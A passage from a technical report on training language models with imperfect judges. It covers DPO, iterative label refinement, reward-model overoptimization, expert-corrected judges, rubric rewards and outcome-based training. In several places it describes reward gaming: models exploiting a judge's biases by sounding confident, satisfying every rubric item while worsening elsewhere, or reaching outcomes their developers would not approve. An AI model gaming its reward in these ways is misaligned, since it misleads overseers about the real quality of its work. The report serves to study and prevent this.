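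The weak penalty is riskier than this example suggests, because most questions have more than one wrong answer. With a weak penalty, the model nearly always gives the answer the judge scores highest. If a correct answer competes with ten wrong ones, and each has an independent 10% chance of scoring above it, the correct answer comes first only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). A judge could thus be right about 90% of pairs and still leave the model wrong on most questions. A stronger penalty would not solve this if the starting model is poor, because it would preserve that model's errors.

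Errors the model has learned thoroughly from SFT are especially hard to remove. If the model gives the correct answer once in a million attempts, and the judge scores it one point above every other answer, $\beta = 1$ raises its probability to about three in a million and $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to about 2%.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution but doesn't need a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives

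$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it disappears from the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. A developer can therefore fit the language model directly to the judges' choices. In the notation of the earlier sections, the loss that *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives for one comparison is

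$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that the judge chose and $y^-$ the one that the judge rejected. Before training, both fractions equal one and the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. To express a one-point difference in reward, the model has to change the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 2.7 if $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 if $\beta = 0.1$, just as in the health example.

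DPO is convenient because it can use answers from any model, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward. The loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely and an answer no judge has seen becomes more likely.

### Two stages with weak supervisors

To find out how the standard sequence copes with errors in both stages, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used small language models as both writers and judges:

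1. They split each training set in half and finetuned a small model on the correct answers in the first half. It then wrote demonstrations for the second half.
2. They trained another copy of the small model to choose the better of two answers. It learned from pairs that combined a correct demonstration with a worse answer, which the first copy had written partway through its own training.
3. They finetuned a larger model on the small model's demonstrations.
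4. The larger model wrote six answers to each question, which made three pairs for the small judge to compare. They ran DPO on the 15% of verdicts in which the judge was most confident, then repeated this step for several rounds.

Ye and colleagues used three tasks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and they checked the final number in each answer. In BIRD, the model writes database queries, which they ran. SaferPaca mixes everyday instructions with unsafe ones that a model should refuse, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. On GSM8K, a model with 2 billion weights (2B) supervised a 7B model, and a 7B model supervised a 70B one. A 2B model supervised a 70B model on BIRD and a 7B model on SaferPaca.

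After SFT, the larger model outperformed its supervisor in all four settings, as Burns and colleagues had found on simpler tasks. But it did much worse than the same model finetuned on correct demonstrations, so there were still many errors for DPO to correct. DPO improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. On GSM8K, the 7B model's accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four.

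To separate the effects of the two stages, Ye and colleagues replaced the small judge with an oracle that checked each answer against the correct one. DPO then improved the same SFT model. DPO also worked when they started from a model trained only on the small model's correct demonstrations. Bad demonstrations alone made DPO less effective, but it failed completely only when the comparisons were unreliable too.

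They then varied $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10 for the 7B model on GSM8K, with verdicts from the oracle, from the small judge, or half from each. With the oracle, weaker penalties gave better results. As the verdicts got worse, weak penalties did more harm, and with the small judge alone, only a narrow range of fairly strong penalties led to any improvement. The exact solution predicts this pattern. A penalty strong enough to contain the judge's errors also stopped the model from correcting what it had learned from bad demonstrations.

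Ye and colleagues report only one learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each change to the weights) for DPO, and a better choice might have narrowed the gap. But DPO improved the model when the oracle judged its answers, so poor settings can't be the whole explanation. The confidence filter also helped. When the team used all the small judge's verdicts instead of the most confident 15%, accuracy after one round was only 32%.

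### Replacing the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues proposed using the comparisons to improve the demonstrations instead of continuing to train the SFT model. They call this iterative label refinement (ILR). Each round works as follows:

1. Split the current demonstrations into two halves.
2. Finetune a separate copy of the original pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it didn't train on.
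4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. If the judge prefers the new answer, put it in place of the demonstration. Replace at most 15% of the demonstrations per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
6. Finetune the original pretrained model on the whole updated collection.

Ye and colleagues call the third step cross-labelling. It matters because a model finetuned on the forum's bad advice about nosebleeds will probably repeat it, while a model that hasn't trained on that answer is more likely to give sound advice.

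Suppose forum replies are right on 500 of 1,000 health questions and the model's new answers are right on 600, with independent errors. Both are right on 300 questions, only the new answer is right on 300, and only the forum's is right on 200. If the lay judge picks the right answer 70% of the time when only one is right, the collection will have $300 + 210 + 140 = 650$ right answers after the judge has compared the pair for every question. The limit of 15% per round would spread this change over several rounds.

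Ye and colleagues argue that the demonstrations will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones. But if 500 of the old answers are right and only 400 of the new ones are, a judge who picks correctly 55% of the time leaves 475 right answers.

ILR outperformed DPO in all four experimental settings. Ye and colleagues also gave DPO some of ILR's advantages and tried versions of DPO that should be more robust to wrong verdicts. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K.

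| Method | What it changes | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Standard version | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two answers | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | Allows for a fixed share of wrong verdicts | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | Corrects the loss for random errors | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| sDPO | Takes answers from two models trained on different halves | 36.2% | 33.4% |
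| wsDPO | Compares the model's answers with the original demonstrations | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| ILR | Replaces demonstrations and retrains | 36.5% | 37.9% |

The comparison after four rounds somewhat overstates ILR's advantage, because a developer could stop DPO after the first round. ILR reached its best result, 38.5%, after three rounds, about two points above the best result from any DPO version. The improvement is modest but probably real, since Ye and colleagues report an uncertainty of only about 0.3 points for DPO's first round.

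wsDPO makes the same kind of comparison as ILR, between a demonstration and an answer from the model, but it still got worse with more rounds. The advantage of ILR therefore seems to come from how it uses the verdicts. In ILR, each new model starts from the pretrained weights and doesn't inherit the previous model's errors, so it can move much further from the first SFT model. The judge also chooses only between two ordinary answers to each question, so training is probably less likely to find strange answers that the judge overrates.

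cDPO and rDPO did little better than standard DPO, if at all, perhaps because they treat wrong verdicts as random, while the small judge's errors were systematic. *PLC-DPO* (2026) makes a related criticism of most methods for noisy comparisons. They give doubtful pairs less weight, smooth them or filter them out, but don't directly deal with pairs whose verdict should be the other way round, or in which neither answer is better.

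ILR needs the judge even though the new answers are often better than the old. When Ye and colleagues replaced a share of the demonstrations in each round without using the judge, performance got worse on every task. They suggest this may be model collapse, in which models deteriorate when trained on uncurated output from other models. The small judge's choices must therefore have contained useful information, even though the judge was built from the same small model that generated the demonstrations. With the oracle as judge, the demonstrations became about as accurate as a model trained on correct demonstrations, and sometimes more so.

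ILR uses more compute than ordinary SFT because each round includes two training runs on half the data and one on all of it, about twice the work of finetuning once. On GSM8K, replacing at most 5% of the demonstrations per round was too slow to help much, while 20% or 30% made the results less stable.

Some errors will remain however many rounds a developer runs. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* analyses a different kind of refinement, in which a strong model is given the weak labels in its prompt and writes better ones. The model can infer from the labels what kind of answer the task calls for, but not exactly how the labels are biased, so its own labels are still somewhat wrong. In theory, a procedure built with knowledge of the bias's form could remove it, though this may not be practical for language models. In ILR, a judge provides extra information,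 but a judge who believes the forum's advice about nosebleeds will reject the model's better answer every time.

### A test with hurried people

Ye and colleagues also compared ILR and DPO using online workers. The workers wrote demonstrations for 1,000 general instructions, spending one to two minutes on each without looking anything up. They then compared pairs of answers, spending 30 to 60 seconds on each pair. The study used Llama 3 70B and ran for two rounds, each with 1,000 comparisons per method.

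ILR improved the model quickly and consistently, according to GPT-4o's judgments. DPO with a weak penalty improved it at first and then levelled off. With a strong penalty, DPO improved it slowly. In each round of ILR, people preferred the model's answer to the human-written one, with at least moderate confidence, on more than 20% of questions. One worker, for example, had described a "random forest" as a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. The model correctly explained that it is a machine-learning method, and its answer replaced the worker's.

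These results support ILR for repairing hurried demonstrations, but they hardly test it with unreliable judges. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resemble their simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. People could apparently still recognise a better answer to a general question in under a minute. The DPO runs with other penalties also reused comparisons of answers from the $\beta = 0.1$ model, which may have slightly disadvantaged them.

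Workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers may have become too complex for hurried workers to judge, or that the model wasn't consistently producing better ones. Either problem would limit how many rounds are worth paying for.

### Does the result hold beyond DPO?

Ye and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. There are reasons to expect the same difficulty there. The exact solution applies to any method that maximises a reward minus a KL penalty, so switching to another such method doesn't remove the conflict between a bad start and a bad judge. Their version of DPO was also closer to online reinforcement learning than usual, since the model wrote new answers in each round and a trained judge compared them.

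But Swamy's experiments on summaries showed that methods that aim at the same solution don't always reach it equally well. Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the story task is also more encouraging, because a language model that could read the stories became more accurate even though its reward model never saw them. An imperfect judge can evidently help a model that has the facts and a reasonable starting point.

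More recent studies of reinforcement learning with wrong rewards have had mixed results. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and a KL penalty, and corrupted the answer keys for up to 90% of the questions. Qwen models, which had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, still improved on new mathematics and science questions. Llama models on mathematics and Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles did worse once half the keys were wrong. The Llama models' training reward rose similarly however many keys were wrong, which suggests that they were memorising the keys.

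What a model learns before reinforcement learning can change this outcome. Rahman and colleagues finetuned a small Llama model on solutions with the reasoning written out, and it then generalised despite noisy rewards. Finetuning on the final solutions alone didn't have this effect. This is a reason to collect demonstrations for the health model in which doctors explain how they reached their advice, even if lay readers judge the model's answers later.

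*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that with half the data wrong, none of the modified algorithms it tested consistently beat ordinary GRPO. Their accuracy was 3.1% to 7.3% below that of a model trained on clean data. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports better results from estimating how often the reward wrongly approves or rejects an answer and correcting for it. With light noise, a small Llama model even did better than one trained without noise. But a developer needs some correct labels to estimate these rates, and overall rates may hide errors concentrated on certain kinds of question.

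Wrong answer keys are also a milder test than a biased judge. If a judge rejects 20% of right answers and approves 30% of wrong ones at random, right answers still earn 0.5 points more on average, and the model can learn from the difference. But if a judge always approves a confident tone, the model can win approval on every question by sounding confident, even when its answer is wrong. None of these three studies combines such a judge with a model trained on bad demonstrations, so it remains unclear whether the result of Ye and colleagues extends to online reinforcement learning.

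Their finding may not apply to every use of DPO either. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports that giving more weight to a weak model's confident choices, with only 20% of the human annotations, led to better results than standard DPO with all the annotations. Ye and colleagues kept only confident verdicts and DPO still failed, so confidence alone can't explain the difference. The quality of the starting model might explain it, because Ye and colleagues started with a model trained on deliberately poor demonstrations.

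There is little evidence on larger models. On GSM8K, ILR improved the 70B student more than the 7B one, but the 70B student also had a larger supervisor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of student size. The students were open models that are now well behind the best, and no one seems to have independently replicated the comparison between ILR and DPO.

### Asking a weak supervisor for something easier

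A supervisor who can't reliably choose the better answer may still be able to suggest what to check. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. In one test, Qwen3-8B solved 43 of 60 competition problems (71.7%) alone and 45 (75%) with comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 40% itself. On a test of following instructions, another strong model improved from 61.6% to 72.1%.

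Some of the improvement may come simply from having a second try. Jin and colleagues didn't report how the strong model did when it revised its answers without comments. With sixteen attempts per instruction, the model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of instructions without comments, 90.8% with ordinary comments, and 88% even with comments picked for having made an answer worse. On difficult science questions, though, comments picked the same way eliminated the benefit, so their quality clearly mattered there.

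Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a useful comment. They judged which comments were useful by checking whether the revised answers were correct. The method therefore needs correct answers or a reliable way to test them, and a developer with only lay readers has neither.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) discards weak human labels altogether and relies on what the pretrained model already knows. It reports results that match or exceed human supervision on several tasks, including training a general assistant. This might work for common health questions that pretraining covered well. A developer with a little expert time available could instead correct the judge while training continues. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) does this by updating a reward model with an expert's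 written comments.

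## Correcting a cheap judge with scarce expert feedback

A small model can score every answer that the health model writes during training, but it makes systematic mistakes. Doctors make fewer, but they may only have time to read a few thousand answers. A developer can use both by leaving the scoring to the small model and asking the doctors to correct it. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the health model against the cheap judge's scores for a while.
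2. Pause, and ask doctors to write critiques of a sample of the model's current answers.
3. Use the critiques to change how the judge scores.
4. Continue training from the current weights against the corrected judge, then return to step 2.

A doctor's correction to the judge can change the score of every similar answer from then on, whereas correcting a single answer improves only that answer. The sooner training against a flawed judge starts to do harm, the more often the developer needs to pause and correct the judge.

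### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to grade the model at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and defined its scores as true quality. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict those labels.

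Gao and colleagues then pushed a language model towards high scores from the small reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They measured the distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that true quality followed

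$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the model gains at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the judge's flaws reduce quality later. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the small reward model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results with $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000.

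With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, quality under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7. If the model moves twice as far, quality falls to 0.83.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the model could train against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the results, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the peak, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

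Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues' curves measure how far the small judges' verdicts differ from the large judge's, but not how far the large judge's verdicts differ from what people want.

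### Why the doctors must read new answers

Random errors in the judge can't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the judge's score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly selects for luck, and the share of the apparent improvement that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in the judge's score varies as much as the quality does, only half of any improvement in the score reflects better quality, but quality still rises whenever the score does.

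Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the model starts writing answers unlike any the judge learned from. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge will reward length even after answers become far too long. Similarly, lay raters may have compared ordinary health advice in which a reassuring tone usually went with sound content. The judge then has no basis for scoring an answer that is reassuring throughout but contains almost no advice. Critiques of the model's old answers won't correct this, because those answers didn't have the fault.

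Gao and colleagues estimated what fresh feedback could add. If the developer replaces the judge at regular intervals, so that training uses $k$ judges in turn, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

In the example above, replacing the judge once, at the peak, would give a quality of 2.72, compared with 0.83 if the old judge were kept. This assumes that every new judge is as useful over its stretch of training as the first was, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption. Under the formula, quality at the peak would also grow in proportion to $k$ without limit, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the intervals become too short.

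A developer who can't collect fresh feedback could buy more comparisons at the start, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement from $M$ comparisons when the model may move no further than a KL divergence of $K$. It grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

With few comparisons, the developer should therefore stop sooner, at a divergence of roughly $\log M$. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion weights supplied much smaller ones with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest judge. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only about 40%.

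The limit applies to comparisons chosen without information about which answers are good. It doesn't cover a loop that picks new answers based on what the model has learned, so such a loop may do better. Aouad and colleagues list this kind of collection as future work. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one.

### The loop on stories and research plans

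*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Christine Ye and Joe Benton, tests the whole loop on two tasks that no program can grade. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. Stronger models stood in for the human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a critique of each output and then scored it out of 100. The cheap judge in each task was another copy of the model being trained.

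Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They stopped training when the outputs began to lose variety, and used the result as the ceiling for performance gap recovered (PGR).

Training against the uncorrected cheap judge recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Even these results required using the expert to find where quality began to fall and going back to the version before it.

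They then tried two ways of correcting the judge. The first was to rewrite its prompt without changing its weights. The expert model read ten outputs, along with its own assessments and the cheap judge's, and wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. It wrote 20 versions for stories and 10 for plans. Ye and Benton kept the three that agreed best with the expert on 800 to 960 graded outputs and averaged their scores. After every 50 steps of training, the expert graded 100 new outputs, and if its scores had clearly fallen, Ye and Benton rewrote the rubrics.

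The second way was to finetune the judge to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the critique. Finetuning on a small batch of assessments made the judge agree less with the expert, so the first batch had to contain thousands. After that, Ye and Benton updated the judge at fixed intervals.

| Correction to the judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% of the gap | 39% of the gap |
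| New prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Finetuning on fewer assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Finetuning on more assessments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with a smaller saving |

New prompts helped with the stories, but almost all the improvement came from the first set of rubrics. Later rubrics gave nearly every story close to full marks, which left few differences to learn from. For the plans, rewriting the prompt was no better than using the judge unchanged. Ye and Benton also added examples of the expert's complete assessments to the judge's prompt. Using the same examples for every task helped little. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 expert samples, but the same method didn't help with the plans.

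Finetuning worked much better, but it still needed a lot of expert time. The rubrics for stories used about 3,000 expert samples. If that is 50 times fewer than full supervision, full supervision used about 150,000. Recovering 80% of the gap then took roughly 7,500 samples, and recovering all of it took roughly 50,000. If a doctor charged \$50 per critique, the samples would cost about \$150,000 for the rubrics, \$375,000 for 80% recovery, \$2.5 million for full recovery and \$7.5 million for full supervision.

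Ye and Benton also tested whether the critiques had to be of new outputs. They took the story judge from after each round of finetuning and used it to train the original model again from the start. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories, but only those from the second and third rounds could recover the whole gap. The first judge had learned only from the original model's stories, and it agreed with the expert less well after several hundred training steps.

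### Knowing when to pause

The developer also has to notice that the judge has stopped helping. Ye and Benton looked for a warning sign in the advantage of each output, meaning how far its score lies above or below the average for the same prompt. If one small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the cheap judge, $A_{\text{cheap}}$, the expert's average score changes by approximately

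$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{cheap}}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The change is positive if the outputs that the cheap judge scores above average tend to be the ones that the expert prefers.

This was useful for choosing between similar judges, but it was poor at warning that quality was falling. The expert's scores sometimes fell while the two judges still agreed overall, and a related estimate predicted improvement in most cases where quality was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can collapse suddenly, for example when the model starts to ramble or become incoherent, and that a calculation based on small steps misses this. Measuring agreement cleanly also took about 1,000 expert samples, while directly checking whether quality had fallen took 100. The developer of the health model would do better to have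 doctors regularly grade a small batch of new answers.

### Critiques and bare scores

To test whether the written critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained another story judge to predict only the expert's score, using as much data as their largest finetuning run. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert on current stories, but the agreement soon broke down, and the model over-optimised against the judge within 200 steps every time.

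They also tried the reverse, withholding the scores. They showed the cheap judge the expert's critique, had it write its own assessment, discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, and finetuned the judge on the rest. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as using the same number of critiques with scores. Doctors might therefore not need to give scores.

Critiques probably helped because they identify the fault, which a bare score doesn't. But the judge that learned only from scores gave a number immediately, while the others wrote out an assessment first. Some of their robustness may come from that extra reasoning, which the experiment doesn't fully separate from the effect of the critiques.

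Earlier researchers used critiques to repair answers directly. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to describe the most important flaw in each model-written summary of a Reddit post. A language model wrote five revisions of each summary and picked the one that seemed to follow the critique best, and the researchers finetuned a model on the chosen revisions. A reward model trained on comparisons then chose the best of 64 summaries from the finetuned model for each post. People preferred the results to summaries written by experienced annotators 50.8% of the time.

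The training set had 5,000 examples, and collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost \$40,000. Each critique produced only one new training example, whereas Ye and Benton's judge could apply a critique to thousands of later outputs.

Either method needs a model that can understand a critique well enough to use it. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the largest model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest only 8.2%. Current small models are much better at following instructions, but a cheap judge may still misapply a doctor's comment about a rare condition.

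### Rubrics as a reward

Doctors can also write down their standards in advance. In its simplest form, a rubric reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. For a question about a child's fever, doctors might give 0.6 to listing the signs that need urgent care, 0.3 to a correct dose and 0.1 to plain language. A clear answer with the right dose but no warning signs scores 0.4, however kindly it is worded. A lay rater asked for an overall verdict might have given it top marks.

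*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a reward for a checkable answer, such as the solution to an equation, is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion. Developers can therefore use the same kind of training for tasks with one right answer and for tasks judged on many criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics gave better results than either alone. In mathematics, researchers have used rubrics to penalise solutions that reach the right answer through spurious steps. Another method draws up criteria for each question from web pages, which saves expert time, but the quality of the pages limits the quality of the rubric.

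In Ye and Benton's experiment, the expert needed only ten outputs to write a rubric, but choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation used most of the 3,000 samples. Developers who plan only for writing the criteria will therefore badly underestimate how many samples they need. The improvement also stopped after closing about a third of the gap. A model can learn to satisfy every item in a rubric while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover, and Ye and Benton found this increasingly difficult to correct by changing the prompt.

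### A model in the expert's place

Whether the high recovery rates from finetuning would hold with human experts depends on how well Claude Opus represents them. Claude Opus writes long critiques on demand, without fatigue. Its scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, but a group of doctors would probably disagree more than that and write less, so the judge would be trained on noisier feedback.

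Opus was also considerably more capable than the models it supervised. Ye and Benton chose this setup because they were studying tasks that experts can judge well but not often enough. Their results don't show that the loop would work if the model in training knew more than the expert.

The expert's scores were also the measure of success, so recovering 100% of the gap means that Opus rated the outputs as highly as those of a model trained directly on its scores. If Opus overrates a certain kind of ending, both models will learn to write it, and that will count as progress in the PGR. Ye and Benton report no human ratings of the stories or plans. For the health model, doctors who had no part in correcting the judge should grade the final answers.

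The results for the plans may also be too favorable because Anthropic made both Haiku and Opus. If the two models apply similar standards to experiments, Haiku needed less correction than an unrelated judge would have. The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

### Sending only some cases to the expert

A developer can instead let the cheap judge decide the easy cases and send the others to an expert. Ye and Benton's results on picking such cases are discouraging. They chose outputs for critique at random, by how much the cheap judge's scores varied when it regraded the same output, or by how far it disagreed with the expert. None of these choices made the corrected judge agree better with the expert. Two prompts written from the same outputs differed more than the selection methods' averages did.

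But this test was narrow, because it only covered selecting outputs from a pool of about 100 for prompts that could hold 5 to 10 of them. The choice of cases seems to matter more when the expert decides thousands of them and training uses those decisions directly.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this by pairing a small reward model, which compares two answers, with DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate judge. The reward model estimates how unfamiliar each pair of answers is relative to its training data, and they send the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1. Uncertainty sampling in classification instead selects predictions close to 50%. When comparing answers, a prediction may be close to 50% because the two are equally good, in which case a better judge would add little.

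The table shows how often the combined system chose the right answer on two sets of comparisons. The system sent 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench.

| Test | Small judge only | Random pairs sent | Unfamiliar pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending fewer than half the pairs gave 86% of the benefit of sending them all. On RM-Bench, whose answers have misleading differences in style, it gave 69%. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the unfamiliar pairs than on random ones, but the system still took only about half as long as when it sent every pair.

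The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues trained a language model with these verdicts. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the model scored 28.1% with the small judge alone. Sending about 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the score to 29.8% when the pairs were chosen for being unfamiliar and to 28.5% when they were chosen at random.

*RLTHF* has people label only the hard cases, which it finds by training a reward model on GPT-4o's labels. If the trained model's predictions still contradict a label, that label doesn't fit the pattern in the others and is more likely to be wrong. People check such labels, and the procedure automatically reverses the ones the model contradicts most strongly. Over several rounds, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on a set of chatbot replies, with people labelling 6% of the pairs. The gain per human label was almost 16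 times as large as when people checked random pairs, and about 5 times as large on Reddit summaries.

Besides finding the likely mistakes, *RLTHF* repeated each human label several times in the training data and left out doubtful machine labels. In a test without these steps, five rounds of human corrections raised agreement on the chatbot replies only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With them, agreement reached 87.7%. Similarly, a few hundred corrections from doctors could have almost no effect if the developer simply added them to a large set of lay ratings.

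Models trained on the corrected labels even did slightly better than models trained only on human labels, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *RLTHF* attributes this to the removal of noisy human labels. But like uncertainty sampling, both methods can miss a mistake that most of the cheap labels share, so the doctors should also see some randomly chosen cases.

The methods also differ in when they need the expert. Xu and colleagues' training run sent 21,363 pairs to DeepSeek-R1, which could handle 200 a minute. Doctors who spent five minutes on each pair would need about 1,780 hours, and training would have to wait for them at every step. *RLTHF* collects its human labels before the language model trains, so doctors could take weeks, but they would never see the answers the model later learns to write. Ye and Benton's loop needs a few large batches of critiques between long stretches of training,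 which suits a group of doctors better. A developer could also use each pause to send the doctors the new answers least familiar to the judge and some random ones, then finetune the judge on their critiques. None of these studies tested that combination.

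## Learning from real-world outcomes

Even if doctors correct a judge well, a model trained on the judge's scores learns what the doctors believe, including any mistakes they all share. Outcome signals, such as whether a program passes its tests or a patient recovers, don't depend on those beliefs. But many outcomes arrive late and depend on much besides the model's output, and a model can sometimes achieve a good outcome in ways its developer would never have approved.

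### Immediate and delayed outcomes

A computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. Researchers call training on such results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each check takes very little computation, so the model can make hundreds of thousands of attempts and get a score for every one.

Election results, company profits and recoveries can take weeks or years to be known. Forecasting researchers avoid most of the wait by using past events. They give a model news from before a chosen date and ask it to predict something that happened after the model's pretraining data ended. They already know the result, so they can score the forecast immediately. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as free supervision because the passage of time supplies the labels.

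Past outcomes are less useful for scoring advice than for scoring forecasts. An election has the same result whatever a model predicts, so a developer can score any number of forecasts against one result. Medical records, however, show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. If a health model recommends a different treatment, the record contains no outcome for it. The developer could look at similar patients who had that treatment, but doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest people, which can make those treatments look harmful. A fair comparison requires assigning treatments at random, as in a clinical trial.

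### Reinforcing the better attempts

Most of the research on outcome training uses GRPO or a close relative. In the simplest version, the advantage of attempt $i$ is the difference between its reward $r_i$ and the mean reward of its group of $G$ attempts:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If two of eight programs pass their tests, the mean reward is 0.25, so each passing program has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one has −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, which is one reason to train on demonstrations first.

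The advantage applies to every token of an attempt, so when a program passes despite a pointless step, training reinforces that step too. It takes many attempts to separate the steps that helped from those that didn't.

### How many patients it takes

Suppose 70% of patients recover with one treatment and 60% with another. The number of patients that a trial needs in each group to detect the difference is approximately

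$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the recovery rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the treatments are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 70% and 60%, the trial needs about 350 patients per group. With rates of 70% and 68%, it needs about 8,400.

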